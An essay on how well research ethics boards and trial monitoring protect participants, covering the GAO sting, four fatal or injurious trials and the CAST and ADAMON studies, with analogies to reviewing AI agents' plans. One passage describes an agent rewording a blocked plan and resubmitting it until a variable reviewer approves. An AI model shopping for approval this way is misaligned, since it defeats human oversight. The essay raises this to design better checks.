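The chair of one of the boards replied that checking scientific design was not a board's job. But a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge, so a board that ignores design cannot properly weigh risk against benefit. Chlebowski's board took the opposite view from the chair, and sometimes deferred a protocol because its design seemed unlikely to answer the research question. Rosnow and colleagues, who sat on a standards committee of the American Psychological Association, report that its members could not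 agree on whether boards should review design.

The best-known test came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the official examples of "significant risk". The investigators deliberately left parts of the protocol vague, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the doctor in charge. They sent the package to three independent boards, which are boards outside the organisation doing the research. They chose these three because their initial paperwork looked less burdensome than that of others.

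The first board met in full, asked the investigators to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, and approved the study unanimously once they had. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device for sale, and the board concluded from this that no further risk assessment was needed. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The protocol also mentioned animal tests, but the board never asked to see the results.

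The second board did ask for them. Its manager worried about infection and sepsis, and its staff called the protocol "awful" and a "piece of junk". The third board wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and details of times and places. One member called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said his colleagues had voted unanimously to reject it. The investigators could not answer either board's questions and withdrew.

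The test showed that a full board, with the required membership and a website promising a "triple check", could approve a study that two others immediately found alarming. One approval from three boards is too little evidence to estimate how often boards miss such a study. Even if the investigators had picked the three at random, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 1% to 91%, and they in fact chose boards where they expected approval to be easier to get.

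The test also showed two kinds of failure. The first board failed to flag the lack of safety evidence, which was visible in the protocol, since the other two boards spotted it. All three boards accepted the forged CV and licence. Nothing in the documents revealed the forgery, and a reviewer could have found it only by checking with someone outside, such as the state that had supposedly issued the licence. More careful reading helps with the first kind of failure but not the second. If an agent's plan states that a backup exists or that every branch on the list has been merged, the reviewer likewise can't confirm it by reading the plan, but checking may take only a single command.

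Kutz's investigators also set up a fake ethics board, with only a website and a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol to add a clinic to an ongoing trial of invasive surgery, and five more companies made enquiries. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the fake board. HHS then approved an "assurance", a formal promise to follow the research rules, from the fake device company, which had named the fake board as its reviewer. HHS officials said that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month and did not check whether the information was true.

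That second approval made a later reviewer slightly more trusting, even though it involved no real examination. One of the boards that turned the device down told the investigators that the company's HHS assurance number had made the company seem more credible. A monitor may similarly treat an approved plan as permission.

Anyone who can choose among boards can also exploit the differences between them. Suppose each board has a two-thirds chance of stopping a particular bad protocol, and the boards decide independently. A sponsor who tries three boards in turn and needs only one approval will succeed 70% of the time, compared with less than 4% if all three had to approve. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that may reword a blocked plan and resubmit it to a software reviewer whose verdicts vary between attempts. Counting the attempts, or showing the reviewer the earlier refusals, would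 remove much of that advantage.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* names the first board as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast said in a statement that it had mistakenly believed its members' professional credentials made the system safe. It agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies and later closed, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

Few people have repeated the exercise. When GAO examined the subject again in 2023, it listed mock protocols among several promising ways to assess boards that had not yet been widely studied or adopted. Randomised trials are even rarer. Nicholls and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2014 and found no controlled trials, randomised or not, of how boards carry out their reviews.

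### Why nobody has measured the harm prevented

Part of the difficulty is that serious harm is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one study in 1,000 causes a serious harm that review could have prevented, and that a better method of review would halve that rate. A trial of the new method would need about 47,000 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. In October 2022, just over 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting participants in the US. Even if the harm occurred in one study in 100, the trial would need about 4,700 studies in each group.

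Lesser harms are more common and could be studied in smaller trials, but they are harder to interpret because sick people fall ill during studies for many reasons. Coleman and Bouësseau point out that a rise in adverse events after a country sets up an ethics board does not show that the board has failed. Researchers there may have started studying more serious diseases, where patients accept bigger risks because they have more to gain.

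Researchers also have no unreviewed group to compare with, because no board would agree to approve a random half of its caseload without review. Some privately funded work, including certain studies of new surgical techniques, falls outside the federal rules, but it differs from regulated research in too many ways for a useful comparison.

Researchers could get around this by comparing one form of review with another. They could randomly assign protocols to one board or two, or to a meeting with or without a checklist. They could also study changes in the rules. Since 2020, most federally supported studies that run at several US institutions have had to use a single board, where previously each institution might have used its own. A dangerous protocol that once had to get past many boards may now have to get past just one. But that board may be better at the job, and a sponsor gains nothing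 if one lax board among 20 approves the protocol. GAO thinks measures of effectiveness would help establish how the change has affected the protection of participants.

No measures exist for the quality or effectiveness of ethics boards' decisions. Sixteen of the studies that Nicholls and colleagues found discussed one or the other, but none defined either in a measurable way. Experts and officials told GAO much the same. Sponsors, institutions and researchers also protect participants, so it is hard to isolate a board's contribution. GAO also reports that it is unclear how boards' reviews contribute to protection.

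Meanwhile, regulators measure whether boards follow the rules. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA inspected boards 1,599 times and found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of the inspections. Among the boards that received formal letters, the most common faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Good minutes are useful, and Coast's showed how it had reasoned. But Coleman and Bouësseau object that a record of having considered the risks does not show that a board considered them well.

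Officials have known about this gap since at least 1998, when the HHS inspector general recommended that the agencies meet with boards to work out performance measures. In 2011 a presidential commission asked the agencies to support systematic ways of assessing how well research participants are protected. While revising the Common Rule, the agencies considered a central database of adverse events but dropped the idea, partly because many commenters doubted that its figures would be a valid measure. In 2023 GAO found that neither the FDA nor the HHS office responsible for research participants had ever assessed how effective boards are.

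GAO recommended that HHS bring together boards, researchers, participants and others to examine possible measures and adopt suitable ones. Its suggestions included mock protocols, outside audits of meetings and surveys of participants. HHS agreed to this and three other recommendations. Earlier drafts of two of them would have set a minimum number of inspections a year, but GAO softened both after HHS objected that this would take inspectors away from other work.

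*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) surveys what is known about who sits on ethics boards and what expertise they have. This could help explain why boards disagree, but we cannot tell from this how many participants are better off because a board met.

Plan review for AI agents is easier to evaluate than ethics boards. A tester can plant a dangerous step in a copy of a project, where deleting every branch harms nobody, and run the same job a thousand times with review and a thousand times without. The tester can also make rare harms common and use a script to count the branches that survive. Staged dangers may not resemble real ones, but that is a much smaller problem than having no comparison group.

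### Do proposals improve before a board sees them?

Defenders of ethics boards can accept nearly all of this and still argue that boards do the most good before review, by deterring the worst proposals and making researchers think harder about the rest. Coleman and Bouësseau make a version of this argument for countries with no system of oversight. They argue that having to submit a protocol encourages researchers to write one, and having to document consent makes them less likely to enrol people without asking. They expect these requirements to prevent the worst misconduct even if the committee deliberates poorly.

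The argument is convincing for that minimal effect. A rule that makes people write down what they are about to do to others will stop some of them, and it would have done so in 1932, when the Tuskegee study began. But most research today takes place where this has been required for decades, and there the argument needs evidence that the prospect of review still improves ordinary proposals.

People involved in ethics review tend to believe that it helps. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, 69% of biomedical researchers and 55% of behavioural and social scientists agreed that review had improved the quality of research at their institution at least to some extent. At least 96% of every group agreed that it had protected participants to some extent. These are opinions, and respondents who saw only a small benefit could agree. The answers also do not distinguish between improvements boards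 demanded and improvements researchers made in anticipation of review.

The recordings by Lidz and colleagues provide a rough test of whether researchers learn to fix problems before boards raise them. If they do, consent forms should improve first, because objections to them are so predictable. Yet boards still questioned consent in 88% of reviews, at leading medical centres whose researchers must have been through the process many times. Most applications also lacked an adequate comparison of risk with benefit. The applications might have been even worse without a board to satisfy, and some boards may find something to say about any consent form. But if preparing for review greatly improved applications, one would expect fewer gaps.

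What researchers learn also depends on what boards object to. If boards object to politically sensitive studies, as in the experiment by Ceci and colleagues, researchers learn to avoid controversial questions, which does not protect participants. Rosnow and colleagues argue that deciding not to do a study needs as much ethical justification as deciding to do it. By that standard, a useful trial that a researcher never proposes for fear of the committee counts against review.

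The most direct evidence that writing for a review changes a project comes from AI research. Under the Common Rule, ethics boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board reviewing a face-recognition project will therefore ask whether volunteers were treated properly, but not what a police force might later do with the system. Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review to fill that gap. Researchers who apply for money from a large AI grant programme there must write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for revisions, and the university releases the money only after the process is complete.

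*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the scheme's first year, when it handled 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and whether data sets were representative. Of the surveyed researchers who had been through the process, 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All the surveyed researchers were willing to submit future projects to it.

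This is better evidence for the defence than anything from the older boards, because it concerns changes to the research itself and not just to a form. But it does not show that harm was prevented. The researchers were reporting on themselves, to colleagues at their own university, and "influenced" could mean anything from dropping a data set to adding a paragraph. The survey also cannot separate the effect of writing the statement from the effect of the panel's comments. In a stronger test, outsiders would rate the risks of each project in its first draft, after the statement and after the panel's review, without knowing which version they were reading. The first part of that test is easy to run with agents, since a developer can ask for the same plan with and without a statement of what could go wrong and compare what the two versions would delete.

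## Approved studies that harmed participants

The medical device that one of GAO's three boards approved did not exist, so the approval hurt nobody. But participants died or nearly died in four real studies that also passed review. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Ellen Roche, 24, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. In London in 2006, an antibody called TGN1412 put six healthy men in intensive care. In Rennes, France, in 2016, a drug called BIA 10-2474 killed one healthy volunteer and left four others with serious neurological symptoms.

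Later inquiries reconstructed much of what the reviewers read and asked, and what the researchers did next. The causes differ enough that no single improvement to plan review would have prevented the harm in all four studies.

### London: a danger in the protocol

TGN1412 stimulates T cells, which help to control the immune system, and nobody had given it to a human before. Its developer, TeGenero, knew that the main danger was a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases a flood of signalling molecules that can damage organs. A letter to the ethics board on TeGenero's headed paper said that the risk "is considered to be low, although it cannot be completely excluded".

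The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) sets out what each reviewer asked. The medical assessor at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, did not query the use of healthy volunteers, the interval between volunteers' infusions, or the measures for handling a cytokine storm. The assessor called the ratio of benefit to risk "favourable", although the volunteers could not benefit medically. The ethics board, which had approved 52 early-stage studies in healthy volunteers in two years, asked about the £2,000 payment and screening for tuberculosis and HIV, and wanted a simpler information sheet and a report from an immunologist. It did not ask why eight people would receive their infusions within two hours. In Lidz and colleagues' recordings, boards likewise discussed consent nearly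 every time but risk much less reliably.

On 13 March 2006, six volunteers received the drug and two received a placebo. The infusions started at 08:00 and were ten minutes apart, with the last dose of the drug at 09:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after dosing. According to Suntharalingam and Panoskaltsis (2006), all six men had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. By midnight all six were in hospital and needed intensive care.

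The first volunteer's symptoms could therefore have appeared no earlier than 09:00, when the sixth man was receiving the drug, so the close monitoring promised in the letter could not have spared any of them. Waiting two hours before each new infusion would probably have spared five of the six. Only the people who wrote the protocol, those who approved it, and the contractor's staff, before they began the infusions, could have arranged this wait.

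Reviewers could have seen this at the time. A textbook already recommended leaving enough time between volunteers, and in November 2005 a report from the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that animal tests are a poor guide to the safety of such antibodies. Several MHRA staff had contributed to the report. But the design was also ordinary. In a sample of other first-in-human studies that the MHRA had approved, the typical first group was eight volunteers, six of them on the drug. The reviewers seem to have compared the protocol with common practice, which was unsafe for this drug.

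The MHRA found that staff had given TGN1412 as the protocol specified. PharmaTimes' *MHRA verdict on TGN1412 trial finds faults* reports that the agency also found some deviations from good clinical practice, but that lawyers for the injured men dismissed its report as a whitewash, partly because the MHRA had itself approved the trial. That complaint about the inquiry is fair, but the Royal Statistical Society also blames the protocol, and the dosing times alone show that it was at fault.

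### Baltimore: a danger in published papers

Roche, a laboratory technician, volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs protect themselves against asthma. The protocol was to have healthy people inhale hexamethonium, a drug doctors had once given intravenously for high blood pressure, and then induce mild asthma symptoms. Hexamethonium was no longer on the FDA's list of approved drugs, and the investigator, Alkis Togias, had not applied to the FDA to use it in inhaled form.

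Anyone reading the protocol could have seen that the route was unusual. *Hospital halts research after volunteer's death* reports that the university's own inquiry concluded the ethics board should have asked Togias for an opinion from the FDA. The inquiry also found the consent form "inadequate" and said the board should not have approved it, according to *Consent form blamed in fatality at Johns Hopkins* (2001).

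Published papers showed how dangerous the drug was to inhale, but the protocol did not. A web search would have found the papers, but Togias had searched only PubMed, a database of medical papers, according to *The Hexamethonium asthma study*, a teaching case. The board did not find them either. As with the forged medical licence in GAO's test, the evidence was outside the documents under review.

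Even a thorough search would have missed some of the evidence. Togias's main evidence that the drug was safe to inhale in large doses was a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco. After Roche's death, the university announced that two volunteers in that study had fallen ill, one seriously, and that the researchers had never reported the illnesses (California Healthline, *UCSF 1978 Study Didn't Report Outcomes*). A reviewer could have learned of them only by contacting the people who ran the study.

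A warning sign also appeared during the Hopkins study. Only three people inhaled hexamethonium, and the first developed a cough that lasted a week. Roche then began coughing too, and she died about a month after inhaling the drug. Togias could have paused after the first cough, but the inquiry's members disagreed about whether he should have. Lewis Becker, who led the inquiry, said such things are much easier to judge in hindsight (*Med School Halts Doctor's Tests*, 2001). A cough is a weak signal in a study designed to irritate the lungs, but it would have looked far more alarming to someone who had read the older papers. The failure to search for those papers therefore weakened the monitoring too.

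### Philadelphia: an entry rule and late reports

Gelsinger had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a genetic disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The protocol called for doctors to infuse his liver with an altered cold virus carrying a corrective gene. Early trials of this kind test safety. James Wilson, who ran the institute responsible for the trial, said the consent form had accurately described the risks, including death. Gelsinger died days after the infusion, in September 1999.

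FDA officials said that he should never have received the infusion because his liver was not working well enough beforehand to meet the trial's entry rules, Stolberg reported in The New York Times. The researchers replied that his ammonia level was within the protocol's limits when he enrolled, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death*. Both statements could be true if his condition worsened between enrolment and infusion. In that case, the protocol's safeguard worked at enrolment but failed before the infusion, when someone needed to check his blood results against the entry rule again. For an AI agent, the equivalent of that second check is action approval.

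If the FDA is right, keeping to the protocol would have saved Gelsinger, because he would not have received the virus. But it might not have made the trial safe for the next patient. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports that the institute insisted that ammonia had not caused his death and that nobody could have foreseen the death. Seachrist reports in the trade publication BioWorld that experts convened by a federal advisory committee agreed that the treatment had killed him, but none could explain why.

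Before the death, two other patients had serious reactions and monkeys had died in similar experiments. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn's gene therapy program suspended* (2000), the FDA said that it had not received the animal data on time, and the lead investigators admitted that they should have told it sooner about the patients but denied that this contributed to the death. Wilson also said that his team had sent the FDA comprehensive data on liver toxicity months before. Whichever account is right, the FDA could stop the trial but relied on the researchers to report problems. Distillations, a history of science magazine, notes that Wilson had a financial stake in the company that owned the technology. He denied that this affected the study.

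### Rennes: a warning overnight

BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Bial, a Portuguese company, developed the drug and paid a French contractor, Biotrial, to run the trial. The protocol began with single doses, rising from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. It then moved to repeated doses, with successive groups taking 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 mg a day for ten days. In each repeated-dose group, six people took the drug and two took a placebo, and all eight started together. Before the 50 mg group started, 108 people had taken part, 24 of them on placebo, and Biotrial had reported no serious adverse events.

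In *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, a report by a French government inspectorate, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016) give the fullest account of any of the four cases. They concluded that the protocol broke no rule and that the reviewers properly approved it, but that it did not protect volunteers well enough.

Several weaknesses were visible in the written plan. The earlier repeated doses had doubled each time, but the last step multiplied the dose by 2.5, when d'Autume and Duhamel would have expected the steps to shrink. The protocol also allowed researchers to raise the dose before they had blood measurements from the previous group. Bial justified 50 mg a day by noting that people had tolerated a single dose of 100 mg. At 10 mg a day, the drug had built up in the body by a factor of about 1.7, so 50 mg a day should have been equivalent to a single dose of roughly 85 mg. But that calculation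 assumes that the drug builds up by the same factor at higher doses. Experts advising the French medicines agency thought this might stop being true from about 40 mg. Bial disagreed, and the inspectors could not determine who was right.

The stopping rule was even weaker. Dose increases had to stop if at least four of the eight people in a group had the same kind of severe adverse event, meaning one that prevented normal activities. Since two of the eight were on placebo, this in practice meant four of the six taking the drug. The protocol contained no instruction for a serious adverse event, such as one that puts someone in hospital.

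The medicines agency asked about impurities, effects on other enzymes and contraception, but not about the dose steps. Its assessors had used an outdated form. The current version would have prompted them to check the intervals within and between groups.

The ethics board didn't comment on the dose steps either. It did notice that the cannabis rules were inconsistent, since they excluded only frequent users but also required a negative drug test. Biotrial resolved the contradiction by deleting the exclusion, so a regular user who had stopped for long enough to pass the test could now take part. The board also asked to validate the information sheets for later groups once the doses were known. Biotrial declined because the schedule was tight, and the board approved the study unanimously anyway. In terms of the four-factor product, the board flagged two problems, but neither was adequately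 corrected. The board may have been too close to Biotrial, which had submitted 55 of the 72 drug protocols it had received in three years.

On Sunday 10 January 2016, the fifth day of dosing at 50 mg, one volunteer fell ill. A doctor sent him to hospital that evening with a letter mentioning a possible link to the drug. He deteriorated overnight, but at about eight the next morning Biotrial's staff gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose without first asking the hospital how he was. Biotrial telephoned the hospital at around nine and suspended dosing that afternoon. The five others taking the drug went into hospital between Wednesday and Friday, one of them without symptoms, and the first volunteer died.

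The inspectors identified three major failings. Biotrial gave the sixth dose without checking on the sick man's condition, did not tell the other volunteers about him or ask whether they still consented, and waited until Thursday to inform the medicines agency. The company replied that no regulation required it to ask about him and that the hospital should have called. D'Autume and Duhamel answered that its duty to protect the volunteers was reason enough to ask. The volunteers could also have acted as a check, since any of them could have refused the sixth dose if told why the man was in hospital.

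But the five had already taken five doses, so stopping on Monday morning would have spared them only the sixth, and it is unclear how much difference that would have made. Starting one person a day before the others would have been more than enough in London, but it would not have helped much here, because the first clear symptoms did not appear until the fifth day. A smaller dose or a much longer gap between volunteers would have been more likely to prevent the injuries. The agency's experts concluded that the drug itself was probably toxic, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016).

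### Where someone could have stepped in

| Case | Visible in the protocol | Findable by a further search | Departure or warning once the study began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 1999 | A known risk of death | Monkey deaths, if reviewers had asked for unreported data | Liver function outside the entry rules, according to the FDA; serious reactions in two earlier patients |
| Roche, 2001 | An unapproved use of the drug, with no FDA opinion; a poor consent form | Published reports of harm from inhaling it | The first volunteer's week-long cough |
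| TGN1412, 2006 | Infusions too close together, with a known risk of cytokine storm | Warnings about relying on animal tests of such antibodies | No warning until all six men had the drug |
| BIA 10-2474, 2016 | Steep dose steps; no rule for a serious adverse event | Nothing known that clearly predicted the injuries | A volunteer in hospital more than ten hours before the next dose |

The most useful change would have been a better reading of the protocol in London and a wider literature search in Baltimore. In Philadelphia, the main failures came after approval. Rennes is harder to classify because the staff ignored a warning, but the protocol should have told them how to handle it.

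In both London and Rennes, staff were following the approved protocol when they gave the harmful doses. An AI agent that followed its approved plan exactly would have done the same. Following a plan protects people only if the plan is safe or includes a stopping point.

### What regulators changed

After Gelsinger's death, the FDA suspended all of the institute's gene therapy studies. Wilson later accepted five years of restrictions on his research with people, and the university paid the government $514,000 in a settlement. The federal advisers also discussed changing how researchers report adverse events. These responses concerned how studies were conducted more than how protocols were approved.

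Review received more of the blame after Roche's death. The federal office that oversees research participants' safety suspended research at Johns Hopkins, partly because the ethics board had failed to take proper precautions, according to The New York Times (2001). Most of the research resumed within days.

The London trial led to changes in both. From May 2006, the MHRA required advice from an outside expert commission before it would approve a first-in-human trial of any antibody of this type, or of any other drug that acts on the immune system in a new way. The MHRA also had to decide before the ethics board did, so that the board could see the advice. A government-appointed group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The most important one for conduct, according to CORDIS's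 *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, was to give the first dose of a potentially high-risk drug to one person and wait for any reaction before dosing anyone else.

One change removed a check on drug trials. UK ethics boards were advised that they could generally rely on the MHRA to assess safety and did not need to do so themselves. The loss may be small, since the MHRA and the ethics board had both missed the same fault in the TGN1412 protocol. But the Royal Statistical Society pointed out that ethics boards were supposed to have statistical expertise, while the MHRA was not obliged to carry out a statistical assessment.

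European guidance issued in 2007, after the London trial, asked companies to justify dosing several people at once, but only for drugs they considered high-risk. Bial did not consider BIA 10-2474 high-risk, and the French agency agreed, so the requirement did not apply to the Rennes trial. A rule like this is meant to protect people when a risk is misjudged, but whether it applies depends on that same judgement. Requiring plan review only for agent plans that someone has labelled dangerous would have the same weakness.

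After the Rennes trial, the French health minister adopted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations, according to a ministry press release. They covered the quality of protocols, the independence of ethics boards, safety during trials and the reporting of serious events, so they too concerned both review and conduct. French legislators had also decided to assign protocols to ethics boards at random, which would prevent a contractor from sending most of its work to one board. *Clinical trials in safety spotlight*, in The Medicine Maker, reports that the European Medicines Agency began revising its guidance for first-in-human trials.

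### Why four accidents do not give a failure rate

These cases can't tell us how often review fails, only how it can fail, because they became famous when people were harmed. If an ethics board had insisted on a two-hour wait in London, one man might have fallen ill and few people would have heard of TGN1412. If it had refused the study, there would have been no injury and no case report. Investigators who start from an injury also know which detail mattered, while the reviewers had to find it among many that did not.

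The Royal Statistical Society tried to find out how common such accidents were. A voluntary association of trial units had counted 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 healthy volunteers between 1992 and 2000, or about one for every 480 people, but it did not separate people on the drug from people on placebo. The society then asked the MHRA for data on first-in-human trials. The MHRA initially refused because its records of trial designs and of adverse events had no common identifier, which made the request too costly. It eventually supplied a sample that included 49 approved studies in healthy volunteers. Among these, only the TGN1412 study had a suspected serious and unexpected drug reaction.

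That suggests such disasters are rare, but it doesn't show that review made them rare, because the companies' own laboratory and animal tests also screen out dangerous drugs. Estimating what review contributed would require running the rejected and amended protocols in their original form, which would be unethical.

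## Monitoring during a study and auditing afterward

Monitoring is easier to test than ethics review because researchers can monitor some hospitals closely and others lightly, then compare them. Several teams have done this by random assignment, but they mostly counted faults in procedure and paperwork. Better evidence that monitoring saves lives comes from an older study of heart drugs, which a data monitoring committee stopped early in 1989.

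### The people who watch a trial

A large trial runs at many hospitals and clinics, known as sites, and the sponsor sends monitors to visit them. Monitors check that participants exist, signed consent forms and met the entry rules. They also compare the figures in the trial's database with patients' medical records, which is called source data verification. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) states that such visits have been standard since the 1990s, at least in industry's trials, and that many are meant to check every figure.

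In a central check, staff compare the data from all the sites without traveling to them, and pick out the sites that look unusual. In the three cancer trials that Stenning and colleagues studied, a site could attract attention by returning too few of its forms, or by reporting unusually many or few serious adverse events. Unusually few events may mean that the site isn't reporting them.

In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. The data monitoring committee can find out, and it compares the groups every few months. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor decides whether to stop it.

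Ethics boards also keep receiving information after a study begins. US rules require researchers to promptly report any unanticipated problem that puts people at risk. But these reports tend to arrive one at a time and may not include which treatment the patient received. When someone with a damaged heart dies, it is very hard to tell from a single report whether a drug was responsible.

The protocol should describe these arrangements so that the board can judge them before the study starts, but many protocols don't. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion to the SPIRIT checklist, the share of protocols that addressed trial monitoring ranged from 13% to 76% across several recent samples.

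### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These people die at about four times the rate of other survivors. In the 1980s doctors had two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats very well, and most assumed the drugs would therefore save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by comparing both drugs, and a third called moricizine, with placebos.

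DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the trial's data monitoring committee first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. The investigators had planned a statistical test only for benefit. The committee demanded stronger evidence of benefit than they had proposed and added a matching boundary for harm.

Such boundaries exist because checking accumulating results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a drug does nothing, one test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but five evenly spaced tests at that threshold give at least one about 14% of the time. The boundary is therefore very strict at first and relaxes as the evidence grows. CAST measured the evidence as the number of sudden deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end, which the committee first put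 at 425 and later at 300.

| Meeting | What the committee counted | On drug | On placebo | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | Sudden deaths, all three drugs | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 | None |
| April 1989 | Sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, encainide and flecainide | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 | Stop both drugs |
| April 1989 | All deaths, encainide and flecainide | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 | Stop both drugs |
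| April 1991 | Sudden deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine | 12 | 3 | Continue for three months |
| July 1991 | Sudden deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine | 15 | 3 | Stop |

The patient totals for April 1989 come from the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989).

The 19 to 3 split in September 1988 looks damning now. If drug and placebo were equally dangerous, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. But the committee had chosen to see the groups only as "Drug X" and "Drug Y", to keep its judgement objective, so it didn't know whether the 19 were on a drug or placebo. It had also seen only about 5% of the sudden deaths it expected, in a trial meant to study long-term use. It decided to wait six months and stayed blinded.

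The committee's decision not to stop the trial in September is easier to defend than it looks, because the data were incomplete. When staff later asked every site for unreported deaths, the September count became 22 on the drugs and 10 on placebo, which was weaker evidence of harm than the committee had seen. Seven of the ten placebo deaths had been missing from the original count. A split of 22 to 10 would arise by chance about once in 20 trials, and it would not have crossed the boundary for harm.

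Waiting still harmed patients. The centre that handled the data kept its own monthly count, and in late January 1989 it warned the sponsor, a US government institute, that the gap had widened. The committee learned which group was which on 2 March and recommended stopping on 16 or 17 April. By these counts, at least 11 more people on the drugs had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest since September.

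When the committee stopped the two drugs, 34 more patients had died on them than on placebo. If the trial had enrolled all 4,400 planned patients and given half of them one of these drugs, the same difference in death rates would have meant about 100 extra deaths, even if follow-up still averaged only ten months. The sponsor alerted the public quickly because many more people were taking the drugs outside the trial.

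No ethics board could have found this danger by reading the protocol. US regulators had approved encainide and flecainide for serious arrhythmias, and a pilot study had shown no major toxicity. Everyone who entered the main trial had already taken a drug that suppressed most of their extra beats, so it seemed to be helping them. Nobody had shown a survival benefit, but that was the reason for doing the trial.

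Visits to the sites wouldn't have revealed the harm either. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the final report on the two drugs, found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or other non-fatal events. The only sign was the number of deaths. Any one death was unsurprising in such patients, so the harm could be detected only by comparing the groups.

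AI agents could cause harm that is detectable only across many runs. Suppose an old version of an agent deletes a needed file in 2% of runs and a new version does so in 5%. An operator couldn't tell from any single plan or log that the new version was worse, and would need about 600 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Review of the plan still helped in CAST, because it put the boundary for harm in place before there was any harm to measure. DeMets and Friedman call that fortunate. Review also improved the second part of the trial, which continued with moricizine alone. Deaths had seemed high during the earlier run-in period, when patients first tried a drug, but every patient had been on a drug, so there was no comparison group. The committee had the trial redesigned so that half the patients took a placebo during the two-week run-in, and that comparison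 revealed moricizine's harm. In April 1991 the committee saw 12 deaths on moricizine against 3 on placebo, but let the trial continue. By July, three more patients had died in their first two weeks on the drug, and the final count was 17 against 3.

### Does closer monitoring make trials safer?

Site visits cost far more than having a committee review death counts, as in CAST, and have a weaker record. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports a study called ADAMON, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive or lighter monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked every figure for every patient. Under the lighter scheme, they checked consent for every patient but other key data only for a sample. In low-risk trials, the lighter scheme checked consent only for patients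 enrolled by the time of a single visit. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site as the lighter scheme.

Auditors who didn't know which scheme a site had followed then reviewed the files of 1,618 patients, spending an average of 2.6 hours on each. They counted only uncorrected major faults in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of results and reporting of serious adverse events.

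They found at least one in 62% of patients, while the team had expected 5% to 10%. The share was 64% under extensive monitoring and 59% under the lighter scheme. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimate that extensive monitoring had almost no effect and could have lowered the share by at most about eight percentage points.

Many of the faults were trivial. Of 292 faults in consent, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had been in a trial without knowing it. Other faults could have hurt patients. In 227 cases, staff ignored a rule for changing a patient's treatment. In another 166, they skipped or delayed a test needed to determine whether such a rule applied, such as a blood count before the next round of chemotherapy.

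If visits taught staff to follow the protocol, faults should have been less common among patients who enrolled later at a site. Brosteanu and colleagues found no consistent trend like this and concluded there was no evidence that either scheme prevented violations. They put much of the blame on the protocols, whose rules were often needlessly complicated and sometimes ambiguous, so a better review of the plan might have helped more than extra visits did.

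Extensive monitoring did seem to reduce one fault that matters for safety, the failure to report serious adverse events. Auditors found 23 entirely unreported events at the extensively monitored sites (about 3 per 100 audited patients) and 50 at the others (about 6 per 100). Late reports were somewhat more common under extensive monitoring, which suggests that monitors were finding unreported events and getting staff to report them. These raw figures don't adjust for differences between sites.

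ADAMON also excluded the riskiest trials, because the lighter scheme would have required nearly as much monitoring for them as the extensive one, so its result can't justify light monitoring of a trial like the one in London.

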